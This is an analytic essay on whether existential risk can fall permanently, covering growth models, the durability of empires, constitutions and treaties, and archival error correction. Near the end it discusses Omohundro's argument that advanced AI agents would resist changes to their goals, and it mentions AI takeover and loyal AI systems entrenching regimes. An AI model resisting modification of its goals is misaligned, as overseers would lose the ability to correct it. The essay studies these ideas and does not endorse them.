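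In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, society can give up some consumption for safety, sometimes by banning profitable but dangerous technologies. The yearly risk of catastrophe is k × A^α × x^β, where k is a constant, A is the most that society could consume, and x is the fraction of A that it does consume. The exponent α measures how much more dangerous advanced technology is, and β measures how well sacrifices reduce the danger. A poor society sacrifices nothing, so its risk rises as it grows richer. Past a certain level of wealth, it starts to give up consumption and the risk falls.

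Survival is impossible in this model under any of these conditions:

- β is no larger than α. Since x is consumption C divided by A, the risk equals k × A^(α − β) × C^β. If α is at least as large as β, holding consumption level and devoting all growth to safety will not reduce the risk.
- γ is 1 or less. Below 1, risk settles at a constant level. At exactly 1, it falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for its sum to stay finite.
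- Growth is too slow. If technology grows only as t^m, then m must exceed (β + γ − 1)/((β − α)(γ − 1)). That is 5 if α is 1, β is 2 and γ is 1.5.

If growth is 2 per cent and the present risk is 0.1 per cent a year, risk peaks in about 25 years and the chance of surviving every man-made danger is about 65 per cent. Gaining ten years' growth all at once would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates, in a critique of Thorstad, that if risk instead stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, civilisation would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years.

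But the risk falls very slowly. More than nine-tenths of the remaining danger in this simulation comes after the peak. The formulas imply that the risk would take about 1,800 years to reach one in a million a year, Ord's figure for natural risk. By then society could consume several quadrillion times what it can today. A more patient society would reach that level of risk sooner, and growth ten times as fast would cut the time to under two centuries. So the model supports the claim that risk can fall, but it supports Shulman's "few centuries" only if growth becomes much faster than it has ever been.

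The model also treats danger as coming from living with a technology, whereas Bostrom's urn suggests that it comes from introducing one. To allow for this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply risk by the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1 and society doesn't respond, each new technology carries a fixed danger, so faster progress doesn't change the final odds of catastrophe. Faster progress raises the total danger if ζ is above 1 and lowers it if ζ is below 1. In this version of the model, stopping progress altogether is the safest choice, because risk is then multiplied by zero.

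In this version, a brief acceleration lowers total danger if society is already making sacrifices for safety and ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 for the values above. I would be wary of relying on that result, and the authors are too. It depends on safety measures that protect against many technologies at once, such as monitoring sewage for pathogens, rather than safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy separately.

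### Thorstad's objections

*High risk, low reward* examines three arguments for a short time of perils: the inverted U, growing wisdom and space settlement. Thorstad finds none of them convincing. He leaves out the argument that AI could end the period, so his objections don't cover the last two of Shulman's reasons.

He considers Aschenbrenner's original model one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects to its assumption that consumption causes risk. Most people who think existential risk is high worry about AI and engineered pathogens, which become more dangerous through research, however much people consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model, in which risk rises directly with technology, meets this criticism.

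Thorstad also points out that safety research can be dangerous. A system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, which is why Ord opposes developing such systems. The newer model does not resolve this problem, because it assumes that β is larger than α, and therefore that a rich enough society can always buy more safety without becoming poorer.

His most damaging objection is that societies may spend less than they should on reducing existential risk. A country that reduces this risk pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, so each would rather leave the work to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their results. They reply that slowing technology would reduce total danger only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They may be right,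 but current spending gives little reason to rule out such a failure.

The argument from wisdom goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought our power had outgrown our judgement. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad questions whether these would reduce risk enough. Some countries contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so a united humanity would have at most twenty times as much at stake as one of these countries has now. He thinks risk would need to fall by much more than a factor of twenty.

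This argument seems hasty, because a twentyfold increase in what is at stake need not reduce risk twentyfold. A united world would also remove some dangers completely, such as the incentive for one state to strike another first. Thorstad's argument about patience is stronger. He expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are. But the growth models work even if voters are impatient, as long as they are rich.

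Thorstad's objection to space settlement is mostly about timing. Colonies would protect civilisation against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are a small part of the risk. A few settlers on Mars would hardly stop a hostile AI that had taken over the Earth, and whoever released an engineered pathogen could probably send it to Mars too. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning, because nothing travels faster than light, but Thorstad thinks they are many millennia in the future.

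If people could settle other star systems within five to ten centuries, the argument would be stronger. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, between 11 and 33 per cent of civilisations would survive long enough to do so. Distance would still be a weak defence against anything that travels as fast as the settlers, and wars between star systems would be a new danger.

### How surprising a permanent fall would be

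Thorstad thinks that, before anyone gives a reason to expect it, the chance of existential risk falling to a permanently low level is very small, perhaps below one in a million. Risk would have to stay moderate for a long time, rise sharply, soon drop to almost nothing and then remain there forever, and few quantities in nature follow this pattern.

A prior probability of one in a million is hard to overcome, since the evidence would have to favour the hypothesis by a million to one to reach even odds. But the sharp rise in risk should not count only against the hypothesis that risk will later fall. Anyone who thinks that risk is high today already accepts the rise, because humanity could hardly have survived for 200,000 years at a risk of 20 per cent per century. The remaining question is whether risk stays high or comes down again. Most threats to a person's life, such as an infection or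 a gunshot, either kill or pass, and very few carry a one-in-five chance of death for period after period.

A good answer from Thorstad's side is that the time of perils hypothesis requires catastrophic risk to fall soon, by a large amount, and permanently. Most of the ways risk could come down again don't meet all three conditions. It could oscillate, or it could drop for a thousand years and return with the next dangerous invention. If large changes are rare, risk may stay high.

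I think this leaves the hypothesis far more likely than one in a million, though how much more depends on the mechanisms. The hardest part to support is that the fall in risk would be permanent. A return to the old natural level would be enough for a long future, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year.

Shulman thinks civilisation is more than 50 per cent likely to reach a robustly safe state. He adds that to expect a short future on average, and not just as the most likely outcome, somebody must be more than 99 per cent sure that civilisation won't reach such a state. He cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that when the right discount rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible rate dominates over long periods.

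### Whether technological maturity would make civilisation safe

Shulman expects fewer surprises because a technologically mature civilisation would have no inventions left to draw from the urn. According to a reply in the discussion of *Stable and Unstable Risks*, risk should rise as civilisation goes through major transitions, such as advanced AI, and become very low once they are over.

Catastrophic risk falls at technological maturity, when there is nothing left to invent, if the danger comes from inventing new technologies. But every technology that could destroy civilisation would still be within reach. If the danger comes from living with these technologies, maturity only keeps the risk at the level it has already reached.

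In the growth model, civilisation's chance of permanent survival depends on endless growth, which seems impossible. *High risk, low reward* calculates that growth of 2.1 per cent a year would take world income per person above 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. If the amount society could consume instead rose a billionfold and then stopped growing, risk would remain at about 1 in 41,000 a year under the parameters of the 65 per cent simulation. Civilisation would then last about 41,000 years on average, which is longer than recorded history but far less than a million years.

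Technological maturity could still make a civilisation's safety much more durable, if it has the resources to defend against every possible attack. Until then, any defence might fail against a weapon that nobody has invented yet. A mature civilisation could in principle work through the complete list of possible attacks and prepare for each, and no later discovery would undo that work.

The same permanence would be a disaster if even one attack took fewer resources than any defence against it, because no future invention could change that. Wei Dai guesses that there is a 20 per cent chance such a threat exists, and nobody seems to have a better-founded figure. If it does exist, safety would depend on controlling who could use the technology for as long as the knowledge survived.

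## How long governments, constitutions and arms treaties have lasted

Governments and treaties control access to dangerous technology today, but few institutions of any kind have lasted even 2,000 years. Researchers have used survival analysis to measure how quickly the others ended. Medical statisticians use the same method to find how the risk of death changes with age.

### Empires and states

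Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. The 41 empires he studied, dating from 3000 BC to AD 600, lasted 220 years on average. This implies that an empire had about a 0.45 per cent chance of ending in any given year.

Marten Scheffer and colleagues reached a different result with a larger sample in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). They used 324 premodern states from the MOROS database and 291 polities from Seshat, a databank of historical societies. In both, a state's risk of ending rose for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. The rise was much less steep than in human ageing, where the risk of death doubles every six or seven years. In Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), Scheffer says that a state's form of government made very little difference to its chances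 of surviving.

The newest study, Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025), supports Arbesman. It examined 168 empires from the past five thousand years, which lasted 298 years on average. Half had ended by the age of 210, close to the 207 expected if the risk of ending were constant. If young empires had been much safer than old ones, the halfway point would have been noticeably later. A statistical test also found no significant departure from a constant risk, but the test is lenient because Ciliberti estimated the average from the same data.

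Part of the disagreement may come from how historians decide that a state has ended. In Ciliberti's data, Rome and Byzantium are one empire, but each Chinese dynasty is counted separately. Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024) counts as an "end" a full collapse, a coup that replaces one ruling family with another, or a change of political form, such as Rome's from republic to empire. Kemp also left out Elam, in ancient Iran, and Venice because their statehood or dates were too uncertain, though both are among the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's data. Such choices most affect the results for the oldest states, because there are few of them. However, Scheffer's team found the same ageing pattern after removing dynasties, according to *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), a Bangladesh Post reprint of a BBC article by members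 of the team.

States do not become safer with age in either account. A group of states with very different levels of risk should appear to become safer as it ages, as in the Lindy effect. The absence of this pattern suggests either that premodern states did not differ much in durability or that the durable ones weakened with age.

However, a pooled curve can hide differences between places. *Cliophysics*, a study of African polities, found that in some countries the risk was high at first, then low, then high again. *Modernization without the End of History* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, groups political regimes since 1789 into lineages in which later regimes inherited institutions from earlier ones. Durability varied between lineages, and the apparent benefits of wealth and democracy largely disappeared once the model included ancestry.

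Very few of these endings destroyed a civilisation. Mycenaean Greece lost its government and its writing, but many other states just got new rulers. The data are therefore much better evidence about whether an institution can last than about whether humanity can survive.

### Written constitutions

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789, excluding the United Kingdom. It counts a constitution as having ended if a government formally suspended it or replaced it without following the constitution's amendment rules. The average lifespan was 17 years. Half ended within 18 years, and 19 per cent lasted 50 years.

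The risk was highest at around ages ten and thirty-five and did not begin to settle until almost fifty. The three researchers revised these estimates for a 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, which puts the median lifespan at 19 years. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, a blog post in which Elkins quotes the book, describes a risk that peaks once, at age fifteen, when 27 in every 1,000 constitutions end each year, and falls to about 20 in every 1,000 by age fifty. These rates are hard to reconcile with the median, since a yearly risk that never exceeded 2.7 per cent would leave at least half of all constitutions in force at age 25. The pattern of how risk changes with age is probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

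So constitutions seem to become somewhat less likely to fail once they reach fifty. They may gain authority as people get used to them, or the weak ones may have failed already. Even this lower failure rate is far too high for a lasting stable state, since half of the constitutions that reached fifty would fail within another 35 years.

Replacing a constitution also need not change who rules. The Dominican Republic has adopted 29 constitutions since 1844 and, according to Elkins and colleagues, remained authoritarian throughout. In Chile, by contrast, the constitution that General Pinochet commissioned to entrench military rule survived, heavily amended, into democracy.

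### What persists in very old institutions

The Japanese monarchy has continued in one family since at least the sixth century. For most of the period between 1192 and 1868, military rulers called shoguns governed the country in the emperor's name. The constitution of 1889 made the emperor sovereign, and the one that replaced it in 1947 made him a symbol of the state with no political power. The family and its title lasted, but Japan's system of government changed several times.

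The Catholic Church has changed less. It still has a pope and a clergy, and it still uses creeds from the fourth century. But it lost the Papal States, its territory in central Italy, in 1870, and in 1965 it endorsed a right to religious freedom that nineteenth-century popes had condemned. Its central doctrines have been far more stable than its political power or its views on how states should treat unbelievers.

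Some societies likewise survived crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do so, according to the University of Exeter's account of the Scheffer study. Norway's constitution, a smaller example, turned 200 in 2014. Ginsburg and Melton attribute its long life mainly to how easy it is to change, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014).

These examples are also survivors, because anyone looking for durable institutions will find the ones that endured. In Ciliberti's data, 168 empires lasted 298 years on average. If they had all faced the same constant risk of ending, the longest-lived should have lasted about 1,700 years and the fifth-longest about 1,080. The two that actually lasted longest, Elam and the Pandyan dynasty of southern India, each survived around 2,000 years, and the next three just over a thousand. The record-holders therefore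 need no explanation beyond luck.

The Local reports that 14 of about 900 national constitutions, or 1.6 per cent, had reached the age of 100. If constitutions had a median lifespan of 19 years and a constant risk of ending, 2.6 per cent would last that long. But many of the 900 were less than a century old and could not have reached 100 yet, so the true survival rate must be higher than 1.6 per cent and could exceed the 2.6 per cent expected under constant risk.

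The age of the Catholic Church shows that a human organisation can preserve a creed for many centuries, but we can't tell how often such attempts succeed because nobody has a comparable count of failed churches and extinct royal houses.

### Treaties on dangerous technology

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. Its initial term was 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. North Korea, the only member to have announced its withdrawal, did so in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons. The treaty has probably helped to keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine.

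The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons and has been in force since 1975, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, ratified it, and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russia admitted the violation only in 1992. The convention has lasted half a century as a legal document, although one of its most powerful members broke it for much of that time.

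New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It took effect in 2011 for ten years, and in 2021 the two governments extended it by five years, the only extension it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. It later offered to respect the limits for one more year if the United States did the same, but the two sides signed no such agreement. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, which ended the last legal limits on the size of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

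Three treaties are too few to estimate a survival curve. Ord's version of the Lindy effect would give the Non-Proliferation Treaty, at 56 years old, even odds of lasting another 56 years and about 1 chance in 180 of lasting another 10,000, but those odds mostly reflect the method's starting assumption. If a single violation of a ban on some technology could destroy civilisation, the ban would have to prevent every serious breach, and its lifespan would be the wrong measure of its success. The biological weapons ban failed to prevent a very large breach almost from the start.

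### Four causes of past instability

*AGI and Lock-in*, a 2023 Forethought report, lists four reasons why governments have failed to last and argues that each could disappear. It does not claim the list is complete.

Foreign intervention ended both the Third Reich and the Aztec empire, which fell to Spanish conquistadors and their native allies. Outsiders can also disrupt a society without invading it. Japan almost completely suppressed firearms while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Forethought cites, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in other countries were visibly richer and happier.

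A world government would have no foreign rivals. Forethought points out that none has been technically feasible until recently, so we can learn little from the absence of one so far. But a state without rivals could still fall to internal problems. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates agrarian states in the Old World. In the simulation, growing neighbours annexed 70 per cent of the states, and the other 30 per cent collapsed from within as the number of people seeking elite positions outgrew the number of positions. All of the largest empires collapsed from within, because few rivals were strong enough to conquer them first.

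Rulers age and die, and power passes to people with different views. Stalin died in 1953, and his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced him only three years later. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

Even so, a ruler who never aged might not rule for much longer than one who did. Forethought reports an estimate by Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Other evidence makes a small figure plausible. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors between 221 BC and 1911 ended at a constant rate, and that half were over within ten years. If old age had been the main threat, the rate would have risen the longer an emperor reigned. According to a count quoted in *Power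 laws in the Roman Empire*, 43 of 69 Roman emperors died violently.

Caplan and Sandberg could both be right. Most dictators lose power before they would die of old age, but when one rules until death, the succession can change a great deal. Four years is also an average, so a few unageing dictators with very secure regimes might rule for centuries.

New technology can change which values spread. The printing press helped Protestantism grow, and agriculture gathered people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy over equality. Forethought expects such shocks to stop at technological maturity. They might stop earlier if one coalition became so dominant that no invention could help a weaker group overtake it.

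Internal rebellion can come from the public, from soldiers and officials whose support the state needs, or even from the head of government. Brazil's constitution of 1934 would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas from seeking re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and replaced it with one that suited him better. Elkins and colleagues regard ambitious executives as the main threat to constitutions, especially during wars and other crises. Forethought's answer to internal rebellion is to replace the people a regime depends on with loyal AI systems.

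### Whether past instability predicts the future

If Ciliberti's constant risk continued, an empire's chance of lasting 10,000 years would be e^(−10,000/298), or about 1 in 370 trillion. With Arbesman's average of 220 years, the chance would be more than 100,000 times smaller.

This extrapolates to five times the age of the oldest empires in the data, and it would be badly wrong if even a few states were much more durable than the rest. Suppose that one empire in a thousand had an average lifespan of 10,000 years. A sample of 168 would probably include none of them, but a new empire would still have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of lasting 10,000 years, almost entirely because it might be one of the durable ones.

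MacAskill's comparison with a roulette wheel, in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, raises a different objection, that the measured risk would no longer apply if the causes of past change ended. This conditional argument is sound. The death rate from smallpox before vaccination, for example, is no basis for predicting deaths from it today.

The table shows how much of the risk would have to be removed, starting from Ciliberti's average of 298 years. If the causes act independently, their yearly risks roughly add up, and removing one leaves the others in place.

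| Share of the risk removed | Average lifespan | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 298 years | 1 in 370 trillion |
| 75% | about 1,200 years | 1 in 4,400 |
| 90% | about 3,000 years | 3.5% |
| 99% | about 30,000 years | 71% |
| 99.7% | about 100,000 years | 90% |

If Forethought's four causes contributed equally, an institution that eliminated three of them would last only about 1,200 years on average. Sandberg's estimate shows the same problem, because dictators who stopped ageing would still face coups and invasions. Even removing 99.7 per cent of the risk would leave only about 1 chance in 24,000 of lasting a million years. MacAskill's reply therefore works only if technology removes nearly all the causes together, including any missing from Forethought's list.

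Scheffer's team gives a reason to think the list is incomplete. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the archaeologist Tim Kohler says that droughts and other catastrophes are often "just triggers", whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. Growing inequality, environmental damage and conflict within the elite might weaken a state over the centuries. Some direct evidence of weakening comes from the first farmers of Neolithic Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest, whose populations recovered more slowly from shocks shortly before a collapse. If conquest and rebellion mostly bring down states that are already failing, a regime that prevented both might still decay until something else destroyed it.

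Such decay might depend on human weaknesses that technology could correct. Scheffer and his colleagues have not established which mechanism causes it, and Ciliberti's data show no ageing.

There is no sign yet that political change is slowing. Constitutions written up to the First World War lasted 21 years on average, and later ones only 12, though Elkins and colleagues warn that the mix of countries and conditions also changed. These figures do not refute MacAskill's prediction, because he expects the slowdown to come from technologies that did not exist during the two centuries studied. But the historical record does not support it either, so the case for it has to rest on what those technologies could do.

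## Preserving information through copies and error correction

An institution that outlived its founders by a million years would need an exact record of what they wanted. According to Forethought's 2023 report, computers could keep such a record for millions or even billions of years without losing any information. Forethought considers this one of the most solid parts of its case.

The record could be a text, a program or a mind. Forethought thinks that whole-brain emulation, a working computer model of a particular person's brain, could plausibly follow soon after AGI. An institution could then restart emulations of its founders and ask them about each new dilemma. Without emulation, it could store an AI system that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length. Neither technology exists yet, but both kinds of mind would be digital data, so the methods that preserve a text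 would preserve them too.

### Why digital records need not fade

A copy of a cassette tape picks up a little noise, and a copy of that copy repeats the noise and adds more. Digital storage avoids this because it uses discrete values. A computer reads a slightly weak 1 as a 1 and writes it back at full strength, so small disturbances disappear instead of adding up.

Larger disturbances can still turn a 1 into a 0. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann considered a memory unit with a small chance ε of flipping in each cycle. After s cycles, the chance that it holds the right value is about 1/2 + 1/2 × e^(−2εs). If ε is one in a million, that chance falls to 57 per cent after a million cycles, and it keeps falling towards 50 per cent, which is the same as guessing.

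The simplest remedy is to keep three copies of each digit and use the majority value. If each copy is independently wrong with probability η, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. An error rate of 1 per cent falls to 0.03 per cent with three copies and 0.001 per cent with five, and each further pair of copies reduces it about thirtyfold. If the computer also overwrites any copy that disagrees with the majority, it corrects errors before they can accumulate.

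Error-correcting codes need much less space than full copies. They add extra digits that each depend on many digits of the message, so that a computer can work out which digits have changed. Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem, proved in 1948, sets the minimum extra space required. If 1 per cent of stored bits flip at random, about 9 per cent extra is enough to make the chance of any mistake as small as one likes, provided the message is long. Keeping three copies takes 200 per cent extra and still leaves about three errors in every 10,000 bits. The theorem does not explain how to construct such codes, but the best ones now come close to its limit.

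### Reliable computation from unreliable parts

A stored mind is useful only if it can run, but the parts that run it make errors, and so do the parts that correct those errors by majority vote. Von Neumann showed that if a voting component fails with probability ε, and each of its three inputs is independently wrong with probability η, its output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). When ε is below one in six, repeated voting can hold the error rate steady, for instance at about 10 per cent when ε is 8 per cent. When ε is higher, the error rate approaches 50 per cent, however accurate the output was at the start.

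John von Neumann's first design for a complete machine required components that failed less than 0.73 per cent of the time. Each extra step in a calculation roughly tripled the number of components, so a 160-step calculation would have needed more components than there were thought to be electrons in the universe.

A better design replaced every wire with a bundle of wires. If at least 93 per cent of the wires carry a signal, the bundle counts as a 1, and if at most 7 per cent do, it counts as a 0. After each operation, extra components push the bundle back towards having all or none of its wires carry a signal. Von Neumann found that if the components fail once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3 per cent of the time. With 10,000 wires it malfunctions a few times in ten billion, and with 20,000 less than once in 10^18. He thought such large bundles were impractical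 with the technology of 1952.

Because the error rate falls exponentially as the bundles grow, a calculation of w operations needs bundles of size proportional to log w. The whole calculation then takes about w log w operations. Squaring the length of a calculation only doubles the overhead on each operation.

Von Neumann's design assumes that the wiring never fails. Gács (1986) removed that assumption in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*. He proved that a row of simple identical cells, each connected only to its neighbours and liable to random errors, can repair itself and carry out any computation. The repairs can never stop, because without them the information decays. He also notes that n such cells cannot keep one bit for longer than a time exponential in n, so the number of cells needed to keep a bit for a time T grows at least in proportion to log T.

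### How many copies would last forever

The same logarithm appears in a theorem about backup copies. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, suppose that each copy has an independent probability m of disappearing in any period, and that somebody replaces lost copies from a surviving one before the next period begins. With N copies, the chance that all disappear in the same period is m^N.

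A fixed number of copies leaves a constant risk, so the number has to grow if the archive, like a civilisation, is to have any chance of lasting forever. Suppose the number of copies grows as log_a(t), where t is the number of the period. The risk in period t is then

m^(log_a(t)) = t^(log_a(m)) = 1/t^b, where b = log_a(1/m).

The sum of 1/t^b over all periods is finite only if b is greater than 1, so a must be less than 1/m. It must also be greater than 1, or the number of copies would not grow. If a is 1/m or more, the copies multiply too slowly and the archive is certain to disappear. The formula gives no copies in the first period, so a real archive has to add a few from the start, which doesn't affect the proof.

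If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each year, the logarithm's base, a, can be anything between 1 and 100. With a = 50, the number of copies in year t is 3 + log_50(t), rounded up. The chance of losing them all that year is then at most one in a million divided by t^1.18, which adds up to about 6 in a million over all time. Because the number of copies is rounded up, the true total is about 2 in a million.

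This schedule begins with three copies and adds a fourth in year 2, a fifth in year 51 and a sixth in year 2,501. The eleventh is due after about 780 billion years, so 11 copies are enough after a trillion years. About half of the total risk falls in the first year, and each extra copy at the start would cut the total risk by a factor of 100.

The number of copies needs to keep growing only if the archive is to last forever. Eleven copies, with no more added, would have about a 1 in 10 billion chance of all disappearing together within a trillion years. Better storage would also help. If each copy's yearly risk fell in inverse proportion to elapsed time, two copies would have some chance of lasting forever, while a single copy would have none.

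Space would not limit the number of copies for a very long time. Under the theorem, the number only has to grow with the logarithm of time, and the speed of light would let it grow at most with the cube of time. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that matter may eventually become too unstable to store information, which would destroy every copy.

### Failures that strike every copy

The theorem depends on the copies failing independently, but a modest number of extra copies can make up for partial dependence. In one of Sandberg and Armstrong's examples, some fraction of the copies always survive or disappear together. If that fraction were half, 20 copies would be as safe as 11 independent ones.

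A common-mode failure, such as the giant comet in Eubanks's example, destroys all the copies at once, however many there are. The table shows the expected life of an archive whose copies each have a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each year, with and without a one-in-a-million yearly chance of such a failure.

| Copies | Independent losses only | With a shared risk of one in a million a year |
|---|---|---|
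| 1 | 100 years | 100 years |
| 2 | 10,000 years | 9,900 years |
| 3 | 1 million years | 500,000 years |
| 4 | 100 million years | 990,000 years |
| 5 | 10 billion years | just under 1 million years |
| 11 | 10^22 years | 1 million years |

After the fourth copy, almost any money would be better spent on reducing the shared risk than on making more copies. Some of that risk could come from the archive itself, for example from a fault in the system that detects and replaces lost copies. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest using several independent systems for this, with a further system to replace the faulty ones. But they expect common-mode failures to be the main danger in practice, because an outside event could still destroy everything.

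Forethought accepts that storing copies in different places protects only against local accidents. Erasing a record stored all over the world would take a global catastrophe or intelligent action. A ruler who controls every archive can have the record changed in all of them, and error correction would then preserve the new version just as well.

### Why nobody can test such an archive

Rosenthal (2010), in *Keeping Bits Safe*, asks what it would take to store a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a century with an even chance that every bit survives. If bits flipped only at random, the way radioactive atoms decay, each bit would need a half-life of 8 × 10^17 years, about 60 million times the age of the universe.

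To check that a system was this reliable, a buyer could fill a thousand such systems with a petabyte each and wait a year. If the system only just met the standard, the buyer would see a handful of errors, too few to measure its reliability with any confidence. The test would also cost ten times as much as the system the buyer wanted.

Manufacturers therefore rely on models, which usually assume that failures are independent and that the software has no bugs. Rosenthal cites studies that found both assumptions false. In one 2007 study, the physics laboratory CERN wrote large files to its storage systems and checked them over six months. About one byte in a billion had changed permanently, with no error recorded. This made the systems at least a billion times worse than his standard required.

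These measurements are old, and they describe systems without the extra protection that an important archive would have. Independent copies and regular checks could greatly reduce random errors. It is harder to show that common-mode failures are rare. Being 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance of one is below one in a million would require about three million years of observed operation without a failure. A manufacturer could in principle spread those years over thousands of separate machines, but a worldwide archive is a single system and can't be tested this way.

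Rosenthal advises keeping copies on different kinds of system and checking them often. A software bug can damage the same data on every identical machine, but is much less likely to damage it on machines with different designs. Frequent checks matter because the theorem assumes that lost copies are replaced promptly. Checking five copies every ten years instead of every year would cut the expected time until all were lost from ten billion years to little more than one million. More checks and more varied equipment cost more, which raises the risk that the money runs out.

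### Many copies or one intelligent system

Eubanks describes two strategies for surviving indefinitely: being many and being smart. Living things mostly use the first. They multiply, spread and vary, so that something survives whatever happens. Adding one independent copy a year would give a 29 per cent chance of lasting forever, even if each copy had only a 50 per cent chance of surviving the year.

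A single intelligent system has no copies to fall back on, so it has to predict dangers and avoid every fatal one. Eubanks illustrates this problem with a game in which a player must keep choosing when to act. Acting seems safe on every odd-numbered turn until turn 999, when everyone who acts dies. A varied population survives because some members happen not to act on that turn, but a single player has to work out the hidden rule beforehand, without testing it.

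A single system could keep its character, but one mistake would end it. Variation protects a population from this, though no particular member is sure to survive and the population itself changes in the long run. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to preserve a fixed set of values, because the same variation would gradually change them.

A lasting system would also have to predict its own behaviour, because it must replace its parts and rewrite its own rules, possibly including the rule that makes it preserve itself. Eubanks connects this to Alan Turing's proof that no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). No general method can therefore show whether a self-modifying system will eventually destroy itself. However, designers need to understand only the system they build, and Eubanks acknowledges that a proof about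 a particular program may still be possible.

Forethought's proposal combines the two strategies by storing many copies of the same intelligent systems. This protects them against earthquakes and broken disks. But identical minds share their flaws, so an argument or situation that misleads one copy could mislead them all. An archive can keep the same text on many different kinds of machine, but it can't vary a mind's reasoning without changing what it is trying to preserve.

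### Reading the record in a changed world

The signs on clay tablets in Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, have survived for more than three thousand years, but nobody can read them. An archive could avoid this by storing a dictionary and working software alongside the text. But even if people can still read the words of their civilisation's founders, those words, like the Bible's, might not settle questions that new technology raises. For example, a constitution that gives each person one vote does not settle how many votes go to somebody who has made ten running copies of their mind.

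A stored mind could be consulted, but it would first have to learn what had changed since its founders' time, and its answer might depend on who described the situation. Forethought proposes restarting many copies, giving each the evidence and arguments in a different order, and comparing their judgements. Disagreement would show that the order mattered, but agreement would be only limited evidence that the copies were right, because identical copies could all misunderstand the new world in the same way. Once a mind has learnt enough to judge that world, it may be hard to tell whether its values have drifted or it has applied the old ones to new facts.

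## Keeping an AI system's goals fixed while it learns

An AI system that ran an institution for a million years would have to learn new facts, adjust to new conditions and eventually hand over to better systems. Any of these could change its goals. As Forethought points out, error correction would not prevent this. It guards against faults in the computer, but a system's goals can change even when its computer works perfectly.

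### Why an agent would protect its goals

An agent will usually get more of what it wants if its future self wants the same thing. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that this would lead almost any advanced goal-seeking system to protect its goals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from his website, gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

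Some agents would do better by letting their goals change. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a system that had lost a war might agree to keep only some of its goals if the alternative was destruction. Omohundro calls such situations rare and artificial, but they could still arise over a million years.

The argument shows that an agent would have a motive to keep its goals, not that it would be able to. It covers only changes the agent can foresee and refuse, and it assumes the agent knows what its goals are. In a talk published as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro predicted that self-improving systems would want to clarify their goals, which they could do with a utility function that gives every outcome a number. A robot that likes both chess and checkers, for example, has to decide how much each game is worth. Two copies of that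 robot could settle on different numbers, and each could reasonably claim to have kept its original goals.

### New facts and new concepts

People's values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Forethought suggests that these shifts helped our ancestors to reproduce. Evolution gave people rough goals that tended to lead to children, and the most useful ones depended on age and circumstances. Developers who understood how training forms an AI system's goals could reduce or avoid such shifts.

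The effects of learning would be harder to remove. If a system kept its goals in a separate file, it could learn new skills without changing them. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AI system's values might be too, so learning could change them. A system that guards elections might learn, correctly, that most complaints of fraud are false, and gradually give less weight to preventing it.

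Even a goal in a separate file has to refer to things in the world, and the agent may replace the concepts it uses for them. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a certain region at a certain temperature, defining temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case it can no longer work out what its goal requires.

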